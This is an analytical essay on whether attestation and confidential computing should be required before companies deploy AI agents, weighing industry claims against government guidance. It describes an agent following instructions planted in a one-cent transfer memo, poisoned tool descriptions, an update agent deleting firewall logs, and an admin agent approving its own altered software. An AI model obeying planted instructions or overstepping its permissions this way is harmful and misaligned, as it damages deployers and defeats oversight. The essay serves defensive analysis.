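Some advocates of confidential computing want companies to keep autonomous agents off their networks until suppliers can attest them. Their argument has four premises:

1. Agents handle data whose exposure would do serious harm.
2. Contracts, audits and access rules cannot show what software ran on that data.
3. Attestation can show it.
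4. What attestation shows is the main risk.

People draw two different conclusions from these premises. One is that attestation is *necessary*, so no company should deploy an agent without it. This is wrong if a company can make the risk acceptable in some other way. The other is that attestation is *sufficient*, so a company may deploy any agent that passes. This is wrong if a serious risk remains after every report has passed, just as a taxi driver with the required license may still be drunk.

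Hardly anyone argues outright that cryptographic guarantees are enough to justify deploying an agent, but some sales language comes close. In Pulse 2.0's interview *OPAQUE*, Aaron Fulkerson says his company's product attests a machine before data enters it, enforces policies while the agent works, and signs a log afterwards. He concludes, "The hardware does the security review. Your team ships." A company that took this literally would never ask what its agent is allowed to do.

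### The best case for attestation

Fulkerson's stronger argument is that companies worry too much about whether a model responded correctly and too little about what the system could technically reach. He recommends "containment, not correction", because a hard boundary holds even when a model behaves differently from one run to the next. He also describes a customer who had wanted for over a year to use a very sensitive dataset with AI. The customer's security staff refused until they saw evidence that the data stayed protected during processing. The customer is anonymous and the story comes from the seller, but it is a plausible example of attestation settling a dispute inside a company.

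Mike Bursell, executive director of the Confidential Computing Consortium, argues that cryptographic guarantees are necessary. At the June 2026 summit he warned that when an agent goes wrong, the company that deployed it and its customers bear the consequences, and that purely reactive defenses are too slow. According to the consortium, he wants a hardware boundary with attestation to be "the floor" beneath everything else. That makes sense if an outside party runs the machine, because an email gateway's list of permitted recipients offers little protection if an administrator of the host can rewrite it in memory.

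The most detailed version of the case is the Confidential Computing Consortium's *CCC response to NIST-2025-0035*, which answers a request for information on agent security from NIST, the American standards agency. Much of it concerns the operator reading an agent's memory, but its best argument is about stolen credentials. Agents often log in to other systems with an API key, a secret string that works for anyone who has a copy. The Consortium would replace this with an identity that lasts for seconds or minutes and depends on attestation. At the insurer, it could work like this:

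1. The agent's machine puts a fresh public key in its attestation report, as in key release.
2. A key broker checks the report and issues a certificate for that public key, valid for ten minutes.
3. The claims database accepts queries only from a machine that holds the matching private key.

A thief who copied the certificate from a log file could not use it. This would help the insurer even if it trusted its cloud company completely, because passwords also leak through configuration files and malicious software. An ordinary identity service can also issue short-lived credentials tied to a key, but without attestation it can't withhold them from an agent program that somebody has altered.

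The Consortium goes too far when it claims that attested hardware prevents "the poisoning of the tools" that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol. A poisoned tool has a description containing hidden instructions for the model. Attestation can stop the host from changing a description after the company has approved it, but it cannot stop a tool's author from putting hidden instructions in the approved release. The Consortium concedes in the same document that some of these tool servers could install more software each time they start, which would put the whole workload at risk even inside a trusted execution environment.

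Monique Dumais of Capital Group is a buyer of such technology. She made four requests at the summit, and attestation helps with each to a different degree:

| Dumais's request | What attestation contributes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable execution | Identifies the software that the machine loaded | Someone has to review that software |
| Enforced data boundaries | Shows that the enforcing program was in place | Someone has to draw the boundaries correctly |
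| Policy that applies while the agent runs | Can identify the policy and the program that applies it | Someone has to write a policy that covers the harmful cases |
| Proof that sensitive data was never exposed | Evidence about the attested machines | Emails, answers to users, and every machine without attestation |

Most of the other advocates sell what they recommend. Opaque has raised $55.5 million to sell confidential AI, and the Consortium's members include chip makers and cloud companies. Dumais sells no such product, but the account of her requests comes from the Consortium, which chose what to report.

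### How sensitive is the data?

Not every agent handles data that could cause serious harm if misused. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and American, British, Canadian and New Zealand partners, recommends that organizations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this advice would have much less for attestation to protect.

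In practice, many companies have gone further. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Your AI Agents Are Already in Production. Your Security Architecture Isn’t Ready* points out that agents already query databases and read documents for employees and customers. A single agent can also combine data sets that nobody meant to bring together, as the insurer's agent does with every demand letter.

An agent's access can also grow. The Australian agency and its partners describe a company that gives a procurement agent broad access to its email, contracts and financial systems "to reduce friction", and checks the permissions only once. Other agents come to rely on it. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in its workflow and uses the agent's authority to change contracts and approve payments. The scenario is invented, but its mistakes are common. The first premise also leaves out this kind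 of harm, in which the attacker profits from what the agent can do, whether or not any data leaks.

### Do companies need proof of what ran?

The second premise is literally true. A contract gives the insurer a claim for damages after a breach, and an audit checks a sample of the supplier's past conduct. An access rule shows that an account had permission, but not which program was using the account. *Trust Is the Next Bottleneck*, a set of slides from the June summit, similarly describes login tokens, permissions, guardrails and logs as each necessary but not sufficient, and hardware attestation as the foundation.

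But companies have put payrolls and customer records on other people's computers for years without proof of what ran there. Fulkerson's own account supports this objection, since he thinks the cloud became mainstream only when security chiefs could cite compliance frameworks, which are standards for audits. *Trust Is the Next Bottleneck* (2026) instead presents trusted execution environments as the solution to the cloud's trust problem. Fulkerson's version fits the evidence better, because only 18% of the organizations in IDC's 2025 survey were using confidential computing in production, long after most companies had moved to the cloud.

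Attestation's advantage over an audit is that it provides evidence about a particular machine at the time of use. This matters most if the insurer fears that the supplier, or an intruder at the supplier, will depart from the audited setup. Proponents can rightly add that last year's audit is a poor guide to an agent, which chooses its own steps, but attestation's measurements don't capture those choices either.

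A company can also avoid the question by running the agent on its own hardware, where its staff install the software and can inspect the machine. Ryan Hurst asks on Unmitigated Risk whether a given workload needs a shared cloud. The usual reply is that some of the best models run only on their suppliers' machines and that GPU servers are expensive. A company's own administrators can also be dishonest. These are good reasons to use attestation in particular cases, but they don't justify requiring it for every agent.

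Matt Wilson of Amazon questions whether the evidence has to come from special hardware. At the summit he argued that every real system combines hardware and software protections, and that software ultimately implements all attestation. He would rather see rigorous proof that the software is sound than have suppliers treat the use of hardware as settling the matter. Amazon has an interest here, because its Nitro system relies heavily on a hypervisor that Amazon wrote. Wilson's point is still a useful correction to the third premise, because the earlier attacks on AMD's firmware and on attested TLS exploited design faults in systems whose cryptography was working.

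### Is tampering the main risk?

The argument depends most on its fourth premise, for which its advocates offer the least evidence. None of them compares how often approved agents misuse their access with how often someone causes harm by altering an agent's software or spying on its memory.

*Trust Is the Next Bottleneck* opens with five security failures from the first half of 2026 and observes that none of the agents involved could prove what code it was running. Taken one at a time, they give the premise little support:

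- An attacker used commercial AI tools to steal 195 million citizens' records from the Mexican government. The tools were the attacker's, so attestation could have helped only if the government's systems had refused every visitor without an approved measurement.
- A flaw in one database exposed 770,000 agents, and a fault in how some servers read web requests exposed clinical databases. Genuine software with a flaw produces a valid report.
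- Attackers poisoned packages that connect agents to tools. A company that ran only reviewed versions might have kept these out, and attestation could have helped enforce that rule.
- Someone sent a bank transfer of one euro cent with instructions in the memo field, and a financial agent followed them.

Sealing the channel that carries the memo would not stop the one-cent attack, because the memo is a normal part of a genuine transfer and would pass through like any other text. The slides claim that an attested design would defeat the attack because this channel would be "attested and sealed". However, an appendix to the same slides correctly states that attestation does not stop an attested agent from falling for planted instructions, and proposes fixed limits on what the agent may do instead.

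Fulkerson's argument for containment supports the same conclusion. If access matters more than behavior, permissions are the most important control, and attestation only supports them by identifying the program that enforces them. Others in the industry accept that agents need more than the original design provides. OODA Loop's *Agentic AI Challenges Progress in Confidential Computing* quotes Nelly Porter, who directs product management for confidential computing at Google Cloud, telling the summit, "We have work to do."

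### The risk from a hundred agents

Fulkerson also has a numerical argument for urgency. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of leaking data. The chance that a given agent does not leak is 0.99, so the chance that at least one of a hundred does is

`1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63`

or 63%. The calculation is correct if the agents' risks are independent. Now suppose that attestation removes a fifth of each agent's risk (an invented figure, since nobody has measured the real one). The result is

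`1 − 0.992^100 = 0.55`

so the company would still more likely than not have a leak. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Assumption | Risk per agent | Agents | Chance of at least one leak | Average number of agents that leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fulkerson's example | 1% | 100 | 63% | 1.0 |
| Attestation removes a fifth of the risk | 0.8% | 100 | 55% | 0.8 |
| Attestation removes four fifths | 0.2% | 100 | 18% | 0.2 |
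| No attestation, but fewer agents | 1% | 20 | 18% | 0.2 |
| All the agents share one flaw and fail together | 1% | 100 | 1% | 1.0 |
| Attestation removes a fifth, but looser permissions raise the rest by half | 1.2% | 100 | 70% | 1.2 |

The example shows that small risks add up across a large fleet, but not that attestation is the right way to reduce them, because the same formula gives 63% for a hundred laptops or employees with the same individual risk. Deploying 20 agents instead of 100 would lower the chance of a leak about as much as an attestation system that removed four fifths of each agent's risk. To reduce the chance of any leak among a hundred agents to 1%, a company would have to remove about 99% of each agent's risk.

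It is doubtful that the agents would fail independently. A company's hundred agents probably use the same model and platform, so a planted instruction that works on one is likely to work on many. In the extreme case, they all fail together, which makes leaks rare but means each one involves every agent. The 1% figure also doesn't specify a period, and a 1% risk per day is far worse than a 1% risk per year.

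The drop from 63% to 55% in the chance of at least one leak makes attestation look less useful than it would be. The average number of leaking agents falls by a fifth, from 1.0 to 0.8, which should matter to a company that expects several leaks over the years. If attestation costs little, removing a fifth of the risk is worth the money.

The last row of the table shows false assurance. A company that reads a valid report as general approval may give its agents more access or drop a human check, and end up with more risk than before. Hurst warns against treating "a bounded isolation primitive as a general trust solution".

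### What a strict rule would cost

The price of the hardware is becoming a weak objection. According to the Consortium's account of the summit, the cost, slowdown and complexity that once kept companies from using enclaves are on track to disappear this year. This is an industry forecast, but it is consistent with the modest slowdowns researchers have measured on confidential GPUs.

Skilled staff are harder to find, and 75% of respondents in the IDC survey pointed to skills gaps. The insurer would need people who can maintain reference values, read audit findings and respond when a routine update makes a report fail. According to the Consortium's reply to NIST, updating an agent with work in progress takes particular care. One method encrypts the agent's memory, moves it to a patched environment and decrypts it there, without exposing it to the host. The insurer could avoid this by letting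 the agent finish its current letter before each restart, but an agent that works on a task for days can't be restarted as easily.

If the same few people also have to restrict the agent's permissions, the insurer should usually have them do that first, because it limits the damage from a planted letter, a bad decision by the model or a stolen password.

Fulkerson expects confidential computing to follow HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, and become "invisible and mandatory". HTTPS became nearly universal after certificates became free and automatic and browsers began to warn users about sites without it. Attestation has no comparable system yet, because few suppliers publish the measurements that a customer would need. The comparison also weakens the claim that attestation is enough to justify deploying agents, since a fraudulent shop can have a valid HTTPS certificate.

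Waiting for these guarantees also carries risk. Jason Clinton of Anthropic told the summit that, by his personal estimate, defenders had roughly seven to ten months before a model with freely available weights could carry out advanced cyberattacks autonomously. He urged companies to use capable models to detect and respond to attacks in the meantime. Clinton also favors confidential computing, as a way to give defenders powerful models without leaking the weights. But if he is right about the timing, a company that refused to use any defensive agent until it had complete attestation could be more exposed to attack.

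### What governments recommend

Official guidance on agents gives attestation a small place. CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with its partners on May 1. One of the guidance's ten recommendations on privileges and authentication is to require agents to prove cryptographically that they are running "expected and unmodified code". The recommendation doesn't mention trusted hardware or explain who should check the proof.

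| Guidance | Date | Position on attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance from six agencies in five countries | May 2026 | Recommends it, as one item among many |
| Interim advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | August 2026 | Absent from the measures that Infosecurity Magazine reports |
| Key practices from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA | October 2026 | Absent from the ten technical controls |
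| NIST's planned security controls for agents | In preparation since August 2025 | Not yet published |

None of this guidance is legally binding. The joint guidance recommends attestation but still advises against using agents for sensitive work, so it does not support treating attestation as sufficient. The agencies call governance, explicit accountability, monitoring and human oversight "essential prerequisites", and they want a person to approve any action that is high-impact or hard to reverse.

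According to DIGIT, the British agency considers an agent unready if the organization cannot "understand, monitor or contain" its actions. Attestation can help with containment, but it doesn't help anyone understand why an agent did something. The agency's August advice followed several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* lists sandboxes, network connections closed by default, a separate identity for each agent, short-lived credentials and the ability to halt an agent immediately. The advice also covers higher-risk deployments, so the agency evidently expects some organizations to go beyond low-risk tasks.

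NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is mainly for organizations that train or test very capable agents, though it may also apply to companies that deploy them. The agencies advise developers to limit each agent to the access its task requires and to route its network traffic through a monitored gateway. They also advise designing security controls to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses. These measures address the risk that an agent acts badly of its own accord.

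More detailed rules may follow. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to adapt the agency's general catalogue of security controls to AI. NIST plans one set of controls for single agents and another for groups of agents, but as of October 20, 2026 it had released only an outline for predictive AI. A week later it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series on how agents should identify themselves and obtain permissions. The Consortium wants the government to go further and define a standard level of confidentiality at which an AI supplier is technically unable to see its users' data. Such a standard would give buyers something specific to ask for and create a market for the Consortium's members.

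The agencies and the industry differ most on human approval. The Consortium reports a consensus at its summit that approval by clicking a button does not scale, because nobody can know in advance what an agent will need to reach. Speakers there preferred to have a person supervise and intervene when needed, while other agents audit requests for more privileges. Speed is a fair concern. Fulkerson recalls that at ServiceNow, a business software company, he helped cut the handling of an insurance demand letter from eight days to four seconds, and no adjuster can read a letter that fast. But the joint guidance asks for approval only where an error would have serious consequences. An insurer could let its agent draft every summary in seconds and still have an adjuster sign each large settlement.

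### Three deployments

Whether a company should insist on attestation depends mostly on who runs the machine and what the agent can do:

| Deployment | Is attestation necessary? | Is it sufficient? | What the company needs most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only assistant on the company's own servers | Usually not | No | Permission checks on every document |
| The insurer's agent in an outside cloud | Yes for the rented machine, if the insurer wants to exclude the operator | No | Narrow access, a mail gateway and adjusters' approval |
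| Agent with administrator rights | Worth requiring before it receives credentials | Clearly not | Human approval, a separate log and a way to stop it |

Suppose a company runs an open model on servers in its own building to answer employees' questions about internal documents. The assistant can't change records or connect to the internet. The company is both operator and customer, so attestation would mostly protect it from its own administrators. That could be worthwhile for personnel files, and memory encryption costs little if the processors already support it. But the most likely failure is that the assistant reveals a document to someone who isn't allowed to read it, as in the junior analyst's case. Requiring attestation before deployment would delay a useful tool without fixing its main weakness.

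The insurer has a much better reason to ask for attestation, because its agent handles medical records on machines that other companies run. Cloud companies already rent out confidential virtual machines, so the insurer should require one for the agent program and release the database credentials only after the machine passes attestation. It should also prefer an AI supplier that offers attestation and lets outsiders inspect its software. If no suitable supplier does, the insurer could run an open model on an attested GPU or accept a contract with strict terms on storage and training.

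Accepting the contract would not be reckless. The insurer's email provider already receives the same demand letters, with the same diagnoses, and offers no attestation. If the insurer accepts this, it can't consistently reject a model merely for processing those letters without attestation. The agent's prompts also include staff notes and earlier payments from the claim file, but the insurer could reduce this extra exposure by sending the model only the extracts it needs. Whichever supplier it chooses, it should not deploy the agent until it has restricted each task to one claim and placed the gateway in front of outgoing mail.

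An agent with administrator rights might install updates, reset passwords and change firewall settings across a company. If its software had been altered, it could do enormous damage, so the company has good reason to check the agent's measurement before giving it any credentials, even on the company's own servers. But the unaltered software could do the same damage. The joint guidance describes an update agent that is asked to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The request comes from someone outside the privileged IT group, but the agent installs the patch and deletes the logs because its permissions allow both. Those logs might have been the only evidence of an attack.

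An agent with administrator rights can also undermine attestation. If it can edit the list of reference values or the key broker's policy, it can approve a changed version of its own software, and every later report will pass. The company therefore has to keep the verifier, the key broker and the logs under accounts that only people control. The joint guidance recommends that agents never change their own privileges and that a person review any request to delete logs.

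For other powerful actions, an employee can approve each change before the company issues a credential that covers only that change and expires within minutes. In July advice on using agents for cyber defense, Australian Signals Directorate (2026) suggests live monitoring, alerts for unauthorized behavior and a way to interrupt the agent. An agent that responds to attacks may have to act before anyone can approve each step. The company could let it disconnect a suspicious laptop without approval, since an employee can reconnect the laptop later, but require approval before it deletes an account or wipes a server.
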